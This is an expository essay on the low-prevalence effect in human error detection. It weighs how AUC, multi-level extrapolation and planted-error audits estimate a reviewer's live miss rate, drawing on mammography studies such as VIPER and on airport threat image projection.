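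Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, re-examined the confidence ratings from that experiment and found that they rose as prevalence fell. The average rating of cases with a nodule rose from 52.6 at 21% prevalence to 57.6 at 2%, and the average for cases without one rose from 15.4 to 20.1. The gap hardly changed (37.2 and 37.5), which fits the stable AUC. The other two conditions showed the same pattern, and the trend was statistically significant.

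Readers gave lower ratings when disease was common, contrary to what Gur and colleagues had expected. If they had flagged every case above some fixed rating, they would have flagged more cases at low prevalence, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. This may be because a confidence rating, unlike a decision to call a patient back, doesn't commit the reader to any action, so ratings can drift up or down without any change in what readers would do.

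Such drift within a test doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the reviewer ranks the cases. But it is a problem for estimating a live miss rate from a table of test ratings, as the first view suggests, because an item that a reviewer calls "surely flawed" in a test at 50% prevalence may not get the same rating at 2%.

Telling readers to expect more or fewer targets also seems not to change the AUC. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups and had them all read the same 30 chest X-rays, half of which contained nodules. According to Health Imaging's trade report *Radiology*, one group expected 9 abnormal images in one session and 15 in another, a second expected 15 and then 22, and a third expected 15 in one session and had no information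 in the other. The AUC did not change significantly. But with 30 images, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest change. It also varied only what readers were told about prevalence, which is different from varying how often they see a target.

Gallas and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 1996 experiment, in which Egglin and Feinstein asked radiologists to diagnose blood clots in the lungs from images shown at 20% and 60% prevalence. The AUC differed significantly between the two levels, as did the hit and false-alarm rates.

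### The VIPER study

Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed a much larger test, VIPER, with the Medical University of South Carolina. It consisted of five studies with 20 radiologists each. Some radiologists took part in more than one study, so there were 43 in all. All the images came from women with dense breasts, the group in which the DMIST trial had found digital mammography clearly better than film. In DMIST, 0.8% of these women had cancer.

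The five studies differed in prevalence, which ranged from about 11% to about 46%, and in their non-cancer cases. In the three "screening" studies, most non-cancers were mammograms that had looked normal to the DMIST radiologists, as in ordinary screening. In the two "challenge" studies, nearly all were mammograms for which those radiologists had asked for further images, usually because something looked suspicious. The researchers told the readers roughly what prevalence and mix to expect.

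Each reader first decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and then scored how likely she was to have cancer on a 101-point scale. The scores ranked cases only within each decision, so the recall decision was a point on the reader's ROC curve. Asking for scores as well probably had little effect on the decisions. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, found that yes-or-no answers and a rating scale gave consistent hit and false-alarm rates.

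The table gives the averages over readers, with digital first and film second.

| Study | Prevalence | AUC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, low | 10.6% | 0.70 / 0.73 | 32% / 31% | 39% / 41% |
| Screening, medium | 26.6% | 0.72 / 0.73 | 28% / 27% | 41% / 43% |
| Screening, high | 45.6% | 0.71 / 0.74 | 25% / 23% | 47% / 45% |
| Challenge, medium | 26.1% | 0.65 / 0.68 | 29% / 25% | 59% / 59% |
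| Challenge, high | 45.2% | 0.63 / 0.68 | 25% / 21% | 64% / 64% |
| DMIST trial | 0.8% | 0.78 / 0.68 | 43% / 56% | 9% / 10% |

### Prevalence moved the threshold, and the item mix moved the curve

In the screening studies, a fourfold rise in prevalence lowered the miss rate by 7 or 8 percentage points and raised the false-alarm rate by 4 to 8 points, but changed the AUC by only 0.01. The hit rates have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so neither drop in misses is conclusive on its own. Still, the average reader missed fewer cancers and gave more false alarms with both kinds of image, and false alarms rose for both kinds of non-cancer case.

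At about 26% prevalence, switching the non-cancer cases from the screening set to the challenge set raised the false-alarm rate by 16 to 18 points and lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.07, but changed the miss rate by no more than 2 points. The pattern was the same at 45% prevalence.

The two influences overlap slightly in the data, because suspicious-looking cases made up 15% of the non-cancers in the high-prevalence screening study and 11% in the low-prevalence one. Readers flagged roughly 60% of such cases and 40% of the others, so the 4-percentage-point difference would explain only about one point of the rise in the false-alarm rate.

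An AUC therefore depends on the clean items in the test as well as on the reader. Gallas calls it robust to enrichment but only "moderately robust" to differences in the study population. If the manager tests one proofreader on plain documents and another on documents full of odd but correct phrasing, the second proofreader will probably get a lower AUC, even if both miss the same share of errors.

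VIPER did not test what happens when the mix of targets changes, because all five studies drew on one pool of 128 cancers from the trial. A manager who plants errors has no such pool, and VIPER provides no evidence that the AUC would stay the same if planted errors differed from natural ones.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Even at the lowest prevalence, the VIPER radiologists recalled about 40% of healthy women, four times the rate in the DMIST trial. They also missed far fewer cancers than the DMIST radiologists had.

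Prevalence alone probably does not account for this. By the first view's formula, assuming equal variance, the readers made only 4% to 8% of the ideal threshold shift when prevalence fell from 45.6% to 10.6%. From 10.6% to the clinic's 0.8%, the shift was about 30% of the ideal. Either something else changed too, or readers respond much more strongly to prevalence when it is very low. Gallas and colleagues note that the laboratory decisions did not affect any patient. The DMIST radiologists, unlike the VIPER readers, could also look at each woman's earlier mammograms.

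The clinical and laboratory AUC results did not agree well either. In DMIST, digital mammography had a higher AUC than film by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.18). In VIPER, film had the higher AUC in all five studies, by 0.005 to 0.047, but none of the differences was significant at the level the researchers had set. The laboratory comparison was consistent across prevalence levels and case mixes, but it did not reproduce the clinical result it was supposed to validate.

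One explanation for the failure is that the researchers in effect tested a different digital system. They could not get the software that had processed the digital images during the trial, so they used a different program, and they did not calibrate the monitors. They also point out that DMIST pooled the scores of all its readers, which can bias an AUC downward. These are good reasons not to count VIPER as evidence against the second view, but they also mean that it provides little support for the claim that an AUC transfers to the clinic. VIPER does support the claim that the AUC is stable within the laboratory, down to a prevalence about 13 times the natural one.

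### What regulators accept

In the United States, makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images must show that it improves the performance of the people who read them. The FDA suggests ways to do this in its final, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). Makers can test the software in real clinics, but the agency accepts that this may be impractical when a disease is so rare that a study would need too many patients. It also recommends tightly controlled study designs because clinical conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

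The rules require "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures", which need not include the AUC, and enough cases from each important group of patients. For software that also helps with diagnosis, PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* lists the hit rate and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-alarm rate) among the measures that makers can report from reader studies.

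AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reports that when the FDA proposed looser controls for detection software, it argued that makers could mitigate the risk of missed disease by showing in reader studies that readers do better with the software. If the same readers see the same cases with and without the software, an unrealistic threshold affects both sides of the comparison. The FDA can then approve the product without knowing how many cancers readers will miss in practice.

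The FDA also seems unwilling to wait for evidence from practice. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology products from review before sale. One reason, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review), was that monitoring products after sale has limitations.

### One curve, two miss rates

Even a stable AUC doesn't determine the miss rate. On the same curve, the manager's reviewer could miss 20% or 47% of the errors, depending on the threshold.

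The mammography data make a similar point with real readers. Take the average reader in VIPER's low-prevalence screening study, and use the first view's straight line to slide that reader down to the false-alarm rate in DMIST:

| | Digital | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in VIPER | 32% | 31% |
| Predicted miss rate in DMIST if s = 1 | 72% | 71% |
| Predicted miss rate in DMIST if s = 0.6 | 57% | 55% |
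| Actual miss rate in DMIST | 43% | 56% |

For film, the prediction with a slope of 0.6 is almost exactly right, and the equal-variance prediction is 15 points too high. With the 0.6 slope, a single film curve includes both a reader who misses 31% of cancers and a reader who misses 55%.

For digital images both predictions are too high, perhaps because the substitute processing and uncalibrated monitors made the cancers harder to see in the laboratory. Film is the fairer comparison because the readers looked at the original films. But one good match is weak evidence, especially since the slope comes from baggage screening and the DMIST miss rates have standard errors of 4 points.

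To estimate the number of surviving errors, a manager therefore still has to find the operating point, and the live false-alarm rate is the easiest guide to it. The second view is then the same as the first, except that the curve is better measured.

### When a comparison is enough

Defenders of the AUC can reply that many decisions can be made without knowing how many errors survive. A manager choosing between two proofreaders, or deciding whether a checking tool helps, only needs to know which option is better. If one reviewer's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that reviewer catches more errors at any given false-alarm rate, whatever the prevalence.

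Hit rates from a test can mislead in such a choice because reviewers' thresholds differ so much. Individual VIPER readers caught from 40% to 100% of the cancers, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 20% to over 90%.

The reply fails when the curves cross. Suppose that reviewer A is the manager's reviewer, with s = 1 and a = 2.12, and that reviewer B has s = 0.5 and a = 1.40. For a straight line on z-scores, the AUC is Φ(a / √(1 + s²)), which gives 0.93 for A and 0.89 for B. Their miss rates compare as follows:

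| False-alarm rate | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 22% |
| 2% | 47% | 35% |

Reviewer A has the higher AUC and misses slightly fewer errors at the test's false-alarm rate. But if both reviewers raise false alarms on 2% of clean items in ordinary work, A will miss 94 of the 200 errors in 10,000 items and B will miss only 71. The AUC also counts A's performance at false-alarm rates that no one would tolerate at work.

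Any two lines with different slopes cross, but the crossing matters only if it falls within the range that reviewers actually use. The manager can avoid the problem by comparing hit rates at a single realistic false-alarm rate, or by measuring the area under the curve only up to the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Both methods rely on the strict end of the curve, where a test with few clean items is least informative.

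The reply also depends on the two reviewers working at the same false-alarm rate. A reviewer with a higher curve but a much stricter threshold for flagging errors can miss more of them than a weaker colleague. Instructions may fix this, since telling the airport officers to be more cautious moved most of their thresholds, but the manager would have to check the live false-alarm rates to notice the problem.

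Some decisions depend on how many errors remain after review, rather than on a comparison of this kind. Examples include deciding whether a second reviewer is worth the salary and what error rate to promise a customer.

Comparing individuals also takes more items than comparing devices, where evaluators can average over many readers. Gallas and colleagues suggest at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader. With that many items, a single reviewer's AUC of about 0.93 would have a standard error of about 0.04, by a standard approximation. Two such reviewers who worked on different items would have to differ by about 0.12 before the manager could be confident that one was better. With 100 flawed and 100 clean items each, a difference of about 0.05 would be enough.

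Those items should come in random order, as they did in VIPER, and the reviewers' sessions should be about the same length. In the three largest studies in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, readers gave abnormal cases lower ratings as the session went on. A reviewer who sees most of the planted errors late in a long session could therefore get a lower AUC than an equally good colleague who sees them early.

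## Third view: test at several prevalence levels and extend the curve

The first two views require the manager to work out where the reviewer's threshold lies in ordinary work. In the third, the manager instead measures how the miss rate changes with prevalence. The manager tests the reviewer with errors in 50% of the items, then in 20%, 10% and 5%, plots the four miss rates and extends the trend to 2%.

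This method doesn't require a theory of how the reviewer behaves. The miss rate at 5% already includes the effect of rarity at that level, whether it raised the threshold, cut the search short or made errors harder to notice. The calculation doesn't use d′, the zROC slope or the live false-alarm rate, so mistakes about them don't affect the result. The extrapolation also covers a much smaller range. The odds of an error fall by a factor of 49 between 50% and 2%, but by a factor of only 2.6 between 5% and 2%.

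However, testing at more prevalence levels does not correct for the item mix, which can bias the miss rate at every level and therefore the extended curve.

### Misses across the whole range

The method works only if the miss rate changes smoothly with prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this well beyond the usual range. In their first experiment, 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. They wanted to know whether people miss targets at low prevalence simply because they answer "clean" quickly and often. If so, people at 98% prevalence should answer "target" quickly and often, and so raise more false alarms. False alarms did rise, but the "target" answers were no faster, and people became much slower to give the rare "clean" answer.

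In the second experiment, prevalence fell gradually from 100% to zero over 500 bags and then rose back over the next 500. The miss rate, the threshold and the time people took to pass a clean bag all tracked these changes with a delay.

A later paper, *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), gives figures for three fixed prevalence levels. Fifteen novices searched simulated X-ray bags, each holding 18 objects, for guns and knives, and learned after every bag whether they had been right.

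| Prevalence | Miss rate | Average time on clean bags |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 2% | 2.7 seconds |
| 50% | 6% | 1.5 seconds |
| 6% | 15% | 1.2 seconds |

The threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions of evidence, rose from −0.3 at 94% prevalence to 0.6 at 6%, while d′ was 3.6 at both.

These levels are evenly spaced in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of flawed items divided by the share of clean ones. The log-odds are 2.75 at 94%, 0 at 50% and −2.75 at 6%. The corresponding values of z(H) are 2.05, 1.55 and 1.04, which are almost evenly spaced too. Extending a straight line through the first two z-scores gives a prediction of about 15% misses at 6% prevalence, the rate Ishibashi and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because the 2% miss rate at 94% prevalence is rounded, and the exact figure could have put the prediction anywhere from about 12%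 to 17%.

The time spent on clean bags is not linear on the same scale. It changed by 0.3 seconds between 6% and 50% prevalence, and by 1.2 seconds between 50% and 94%. If misses depend on both the threshold for flagging and when people stop searching, the miss rates may follow a straight line only because two curved effects happen to offset each other, and the line could bend outside the tested range.

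### Four curves through three points

The tool search that established the low-prevalence effect, with 7%, 16% and 30% misses at 50%, 10% and 1% prevalence, shows how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose someone wants the miss rate at 0.1%, which is closer to the rates in cancer screening. Two simple choices are a straight line in z(H) against log-odds and a straight line in the miss rate against the logarithm of prevalence. With p for prevalence and M for the miss rate in percentage points, least squares gives

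z(H) = 1.47 + 0.207 × ln(p / (1 − p))

M = 2.7 − 13.6 × log₁₀(p)

At 0.1% prevalence, the log-odds are −6.91, so the first line gives z(H) = 0.04 and a miss rate of about 48%. The second line gives a miss rate of 2.7 + 40.7, or about 43%.

Other curves are possible. The miss rate might level off as prevalence falls, for example along M = 40 / (1 + 7.37 × p^0.676), which never exceeds 40%. Or it might multiply by 2.3 with each tenfold fall in prevalence. The table shows the miss rates from all four curves.

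| Curve | At 50% | At 10% | At 1% | At 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 7% | 16% | 30% | | |
| Straight in z(H) against log-odds | 7.1% | 15.6% | 30.3% | 25% | 48% |
| Straight in M against log prevalence | 6.8% | 16.3% | 29.9% | 26% | 43% |
| Levels off at 40% | 7.1% | 15.7% | 30.1% | 26% | 37% |
| Grows by a constant factor | 7.6% | 13.8% | 31.9% | 25% | 74% |

Three of the curves come within half a percentage point of every measured value, but they differ by 11 points at 0.1% prevalence. Collecting more data at the same three levels would hardly help, because even with 400 targets at 1% prevalence, a miss rate of 30% has a standard error of 2.3 points, several times the differences between these curves at the tested levels.

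The constant-factor curve fits slightly worse, but two points of error would not be enough to reject it. A better check is to leave out the lowest prevalence level and predict its miss rate from the others. Fitted only to the results at 50% and 10%, the constant-factor curve predicts 52% misses at 1%, far above the 30% that the volunteers missed. The line in z(H) predicts 32% and the line in M predicts 29%, so this check rules out the constant-factor curve but doesn't show which of the other two is better.

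At 2% prevalence, all four curves give a miss rate of 25% or 26%, because 2% lies between levels that the experimenters tested. The choice of curve matters a great deal, however, at a tenth of the lowest tested prevalence.

### Borrowing a slope from other experiments

A manager who has tested only at 50% prevalence might take the slope from published experiments. Peltier and Becker (2017) provide another slope in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They had 141 students look for a rotated T among similar shapes in displays of 24 items. The students found 58% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%.

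The table compares this result with those from Ishibashi and colleagues and from three experiments described earlier. The last column shows how much z(H) falls when the odds of a target fall tenfold.

| Experiment | Prevalence | Miss rate | Multiplier | Fall in z(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | 50% to 1% | 7% to 30% | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| Baggage search with guns and knives | 50% to 1% | 18% to 40% | 2.2 | 0.33 |
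| Ishibashi and colleagues | 50% to 6% | 6% to 15% | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| Peltier and Becker | 50% to 10% | 42% to 60% | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| VIPER, film mammograms | 46% to 11% | 23% to 31% | 1.3 | 0.29 |

The multipliers are hard to compare because they depend on how far prevalence fell and on how many targets people missed to begin with. The slopes agree more closely, and the tool search and the letter search have the same slope even though one started from a 7% miss rate and the other from 42%.

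Applying these slopes to the manager's 20% miss rate gives 36% to 49% at 2% prevalence, compared with 44% and 86% from the multipliers. The narrower range is more believable, but all five experiments used images.

### Below 1%

Most of the evidence comes from prevalence levels of 1% or higher. Caruso and colleagues included only experiments whose lower prevalence was between 1% and 30%. They also measured the difference between prevalence levels in percentage points. On that scale, a drop from 50% to 10% (40 points) looks similar to a drop from 50% to 1% (49 points), but in log-odds the second drop is about twice as large. If misses follow the log-odds of prevalence, an analysis of percentage-point differences could easily understate the effect of making targets rarer.

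Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for prohibited items in X-rayed bags, provides data at lower frequencies. Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed players' searches in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Some kinds of item appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, and players were very bad at finding them. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a post by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the data covered about 200 million trials and quotes Mitroff as saying that the researchers had replicated the effect several times.

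Mitroff and Biggs describe the relationship as logarithmic, which favours a straight line against the logarithm of prevalence over a curve that levels off at a fairly low miss rate. It also suggests that a line fitted above 1% can be extended to lower prevalence. But the frequencies in the game are for particular kinds of item, and one kind can be extremely rare even when many bags contain something prohibited. A player who seldom sees one kind of weapon may still expect to find a weapon in the next bag, whereas people doing ordinary review at 0.1% prevalence expect to find nothing.

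The reasons for missing the target may differ too. In a report by Medical Xpress (2013), Mitroff suggests that people may become attuned to frequent items at the expense of others. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* supports this on a smaller scale, showing that people looking for several targets at once did better on each target the more common it was. The game is therefore better evidence about a rare kind of error, such as a reversed clause among hundreds of typos, than about work where every kind of error is rare. Rare items may also have been less familiar to players, or harder to see.

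One reason to expect the curve to flatten is that people seem to judge prevalence from recent items. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from the delay in their gradual experiment that people use about the last four dozen bags. In a run of 50 items, the chance of seeing no target is 61% at 1% prevalence and 95% at 0.1%. A reviewer who went only by the last 50 items would often see no targets at either level, and so would have little reason to behave differently.

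The memory may be longer than that. Ishibashi and colleagues found that the share of targets among the last 5 to 20 bags had no reliable effect on how long people searched bags without a target. In a separate letter search with more people and more trials, the effect was small. They concluded that people build up an estimate slowly, over a fairly long history. After 300 bags, their novices estimated the prevalence at 7% on average, when it was 6%. With a longer memory, the flattening would start at a lower prevalence. Whether the memory is short or long, a test at 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% could not reveal the flattening, because the curve might be straight over that range and bend below it.

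### Where to spend the items

A tester usually has a fixed number of items to divide between the prevalence levels. Dividing them equally leaves the fewest errors at the lowest level, which matters most for the extrapolation. The table compares two ways of dividing 4,000 items, on the assumption that the manager's reviewer misses 20% of errors at 50% prevalence and that the miss rate follows the slope from the tool search.

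| Prevalence | Miss rate | Equal split: items | Errors | Standard error | Weighted split: items | Errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1,000 | 500 | 1.8 points | 300 | 150 | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 29% | 1,000 | 200 | 3.2 | 300 | 60 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 35% | 1,000 | 100 | 4.8 | 400 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 41% | 1,000 | 50 | 7.0 | 3,000 | 150 | 4.0 |
| Predicted at 2% | 49% | | | 6.0 | | | 5.3 |

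The last row is the standard error of the prediction from a straight line in z(H), with each level weighted by its precision. Moving three quarters of the items to the lowest level makes the prediction somewhat more precise. It also gives the manager a fairly good estimate at 5%, which is useful whichever curve is right.

If the line were certain to be straight, the best design would have only two levels, with about 92% of the items at 5% prevalence and the rest at 50%, and the standard error would be 5.1 points. But a straight line passes through any two points, so the manager could not detect a bend with this design. Adding middle levels helps only weakly. In the equal split, a bend that changed the miss rate at 10% prevalence by five points would be about the size of the standard error.

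Suppose instead that the manager put all 4,000 items into one test at 2% prevalence, with 80 planted errors. The standard error would be 5.6 points, almost the same as for the prediction, and the manager would need no curve. Extending a line magnifies the uncertainty in the points used to fit it, which cancels most of the precision gained by planting more errors at the higher levels. For natural rates like the manager's, testing at several levels and extending the curve therefore saves hardly any items.

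The saving is larger when natural prevalence is much lower. At 0.1%, 4,000 items would contain only four errors, so a direct test would be useless. A test at 1% and above would still give a prediction. But when extended that far, the three curves that fitted the tool search gave predictions from 37% to 48%, and no standard error includes that spread.

### When one level affects the next

In Wolfe and Van Wert's gradual experiment, each prevalence occurred twice, once on the way down and once on the way up, and people behaved differently the second time. On the way down, they still acted as if targets were more common than they were. If the manager starts at 50% and steps down to 5%, the reviewer would likewise miss too few errors at each new level, and the curve would look flatter than it is.

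A settling-in period reduces this. Ishibashi and colleagues gave each level a block of 300 bags and discarded the first 50. Peltier and Becker gave their students 50 practice displays at the new prevalence before each block. Settling in would take up half of a 100-item block, so a tester should use a few long blocks rather than many short ones. Fifty items may also be too few at the lowest levels, because they contain on average only two or three errors at 5% prevalence and one at 2%.

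The order of the levels should vary between reviewers. Ishibashi and colleagues balanced it across their novices, and Peltier and Becker randomized it for each student. If there is only one reviewer, the manager can step down through the levels and then back up, using half of each level's items in each direction. Averaging the two passes removes much of the delay, and the difference between them shows how large the delay was.

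Telling people the new prevalence affects their miss rate less than experiencing it does. Ishibashi and colleagues describe experiments by Lau and Huang in which the background colour indicated whether a target had a 50% or a 10% chance of being present. The colours changed how long people searched before they answered "clean", but misses followed the overall prevalence. When Ishibashi and colleagues used cues that were always accurate, they too found only a modest effect on search times. A manager who mixed batches from different levels and labelled each with its error rate would therefore probably measure roughly the same miss rate at every level.

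Mixing the levels can also let the prevalence at one level affect performance at another. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, Son, Park and Hyun (2016) had people switch between two searches, one with a prevalence of 10%, 50% or 90% and the other fixed at 50%. The prevalence of the first search affected performance in the second only when the two used identical items. Documents in a multi-level test would normally look alike, so the same thing could happen there, though this study is only a conference abstract. Running the levels in separate blocks may not prevent the problem, since Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a short run of common targets, with feedback, changed people's thresholds in later blocks where targets were rare.

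The low-prevalence effect may also depend on feedback, since it disappeared without feedback in some experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite. Ishibashi and colleagues showed people every target they had missed, so a curve measured that way could be too steep for a reviewer who normally gets no feedback.

Using a separate group of reviewers for each level would prevent contamination but require many more reviewers. People differ a lot in how many targets they find, and these differences cancel out only when the same people take both tests. Given the variation in Peltier and Becker's data, testing 20 people at both 50% and 10% prevalence would measure the average change in the miss rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Separate groups would need about 54 people each to match that precision.

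Testing separate groups also shows only the average change, which may be a poor guide to one reviewer. Peltier and Becker's students had a miss rate that averaged 18 points higher at 10% prevalence than at 50%. The individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 12 points, even after allowing for chance, since each student had only 27 targets at each level. Students who did well at one level tended to do well at the other (the correlation was 0.67), so a test at 50% can help a manager choose between reviewers even when it cannot predict how many errors either will miss.

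## Fourth view: measure misses at the natural rate

At the manager's natural prevalence of 2%, extending a curve takes about as many items as testing at 2% directly. Under the fourth view, the manager hides a few known errors in documents the reviewer is already checking and counts how many the reviewer catches, which requires neither a curve nor a separate test.

Suppose the manager plants 50 errors in the next 25,000 documents. About 500 of those documents already contain errors, so prevalence rises only from 2% to 2.2%. Even with the steepest slope from the image-search experiments, this rise would lower the miss rate by less than one percentage point. The reviewer has the usual deadlines and feedback and believes a customer will read every document. The result already includes whatever effect rarity has on the reviewer, as it does when testing at several prevalence levels, but the manager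 no longer has to choose a curve.

The reviewer does almost no extra reading. But the manager has to wait until the reviewer has read 25,000 documents, and must remove every planted error before a document goes out. Planted errors may also change how the reviewer treats real ones, which can't be detected by counting planted errors. The mix of items can still bias the result, even at exactly the natural prevalence.

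### Known cancers in a working clinic

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tried this in the breast-screening service of a US hospital. A radiologist on the research team chose 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Screening had caught some of the cancers. Others came from examinations one or two years earlier, which the original reader had passed as normal although the tumour was visible in hindsight. The women in the other 50 cases showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

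Over nine months, the researchers added these cases to the queue that the hospital's 14 breast radiologists read in batches, a few hours or days after the women's visits. Each planted case had a fictitious name and patient number. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Each planted case went through the queue once, so only one radiologist read it. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

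Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in an experiment, and half the cases showed cancer.

| | Live work, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In live work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight, so none of the 15 was impossible to see.

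Each radiologist read only about eight planted cases in live work. Evans and colleagues therefore treated the whole practice as a single observer, and their data can't show how much any one radiologist's miss rate changed. The six radiologists who took part in both phases had read 41% of the planted cases in live work. Those readings alone showed the same pattern, but they covered only about 20 cancers. Memory doesn't seem to explain the result, since leaving out cases that a laboratory reader had already seen in live work made no real difference.

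The laboratory differed from the clinic in ways other than prevalence. For example, no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory answers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. They also explain why nobody can run a comparison in which only prevalence differs. Radiologists would notice at once if 10% of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

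These differences make it harder to say that prevalence caused the extra misses. They matter much less to someone who only wants to know the miss rate in live work, because that rate should reflect the effects of everything else about the clinic too.

The 30% is still a rough estimate. With 50 cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The practice's miss rate for the cancers it ordinarily sees may also be different, because the researchers deliberately included cancers that an earlier reader had missed.

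The same data can be used to test the first view. Given only the laboratory results and the live false-alarm rate of 20%, the straight-line formula predicts a live miss rate of 17% with equal variance, or 15% with a slope of 0.6. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. There were only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, so the gap could be due to chance, but measuring misses in live work avoids this kind of error.

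### How many planted items are too many?

Going from 0.3% to 1% more than triples the prevalence. The figures imply that the practice read roughly 7,000 mammograms during the nine months, of which about 20 would have shown a natural cancer. The planted cancers therefore outnumbered the natural ones by more than two to one.

Evans and colleagues considered the increase too small to affect misses. But if misses still follow the log-odds of prevalence at prevalences this low, the slopes from the earlier experiments imply a miss rate of 35% to 39% at 0.3% prevalence, instead of 30%. The radiologists may not have noticed the change, however, since each encountered only about four planted cancers in nine months.

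A cautious tester should compare the number of planted errors with the number of natural errors, not the number of items. To keep planted errors at a tenth of the natural ones, a tester who plants k errors at natural prevalence p needs 10k / p items. For 50 planted errors, that is 25,000 items at 2% prevalence but about 167,000 at 0.3%, which would have taken this practice around 18 years. The fourth view is much more practical for the manager than for a cancer clinic.

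### Fictional threats at airports

Airports routinely plant targets in live work. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images that security officers (screeners) inspect. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that TIP typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags.

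For cabin baggage, the software superimposes a threat at a random position on the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. Hold-baggage screeners often work where they can't see the bags, so the software can show them a complete stored image instead. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a hold-baggage system that could measure false alarms as well as hits because half of its stored images were harmless.

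A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff examine the bag. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss. On the early US machines described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), a miss also stopped the conveyor belt, and the screener had to search the bag. The radiologists, by contrast, were not told about the planted cancers they missed.

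European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) page *Covert Testing* explains that the agency evaluates officers on the images they detect and adapts their training accordingly. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that individual airports had not sent complete results to TSA's national database, which limited how the results could be used for training.

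TIP measures misses at a prevalence far above the natural prevalence of bombs and guns. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites a field study in which 4% of images contained a fictional threat. Part of TIP's purpose is to raise prevalence, which should make screeners less likely to miss real threats. Because airports run TIP permanently, screeners ordinarily work at the raised prevalence, so the miss rate it measures applies to their ordinary work. If a manager plants errors heavily for a month and then stops, the miss rate was measured at a higher prevalence than the one that applies afterward.

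The larger problem is that some fictional threats don't look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger first interviewed nine screeners about the flaws they had noticed. They then had 51 others rate 600 cabin-baggage images from a European airport, and at least 12 people rated each image. The sample included extra images that screeners had missed at work, and the researchers corrected for this.

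The screeners judged that 24% of the images had visible flaws in how the software had placed the threat, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged that 26% showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. That share was 8% when the threat was in a bag or suitcase and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. Screeners could report only the flaws they noticed, so the true share may be higher.

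Such images are usually easier to spot than a real threat, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP hit rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%. If screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, all the misses would have been among the other 66% of images, and the miss rate for those would have been 18%, compared with 12% overall.

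Buser and colleagues compared about 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners at one airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower hit rate than on TIP images. But screeners who did better on TIP also did better in the covert tests, with an increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. TIP therefore helps identify the better screeners, even though its miss rate is too low.

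The planted images can also become too familiar. Over the four years of data, hit rates rose and the differences between screeners shrank. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The airport drew on two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, required 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

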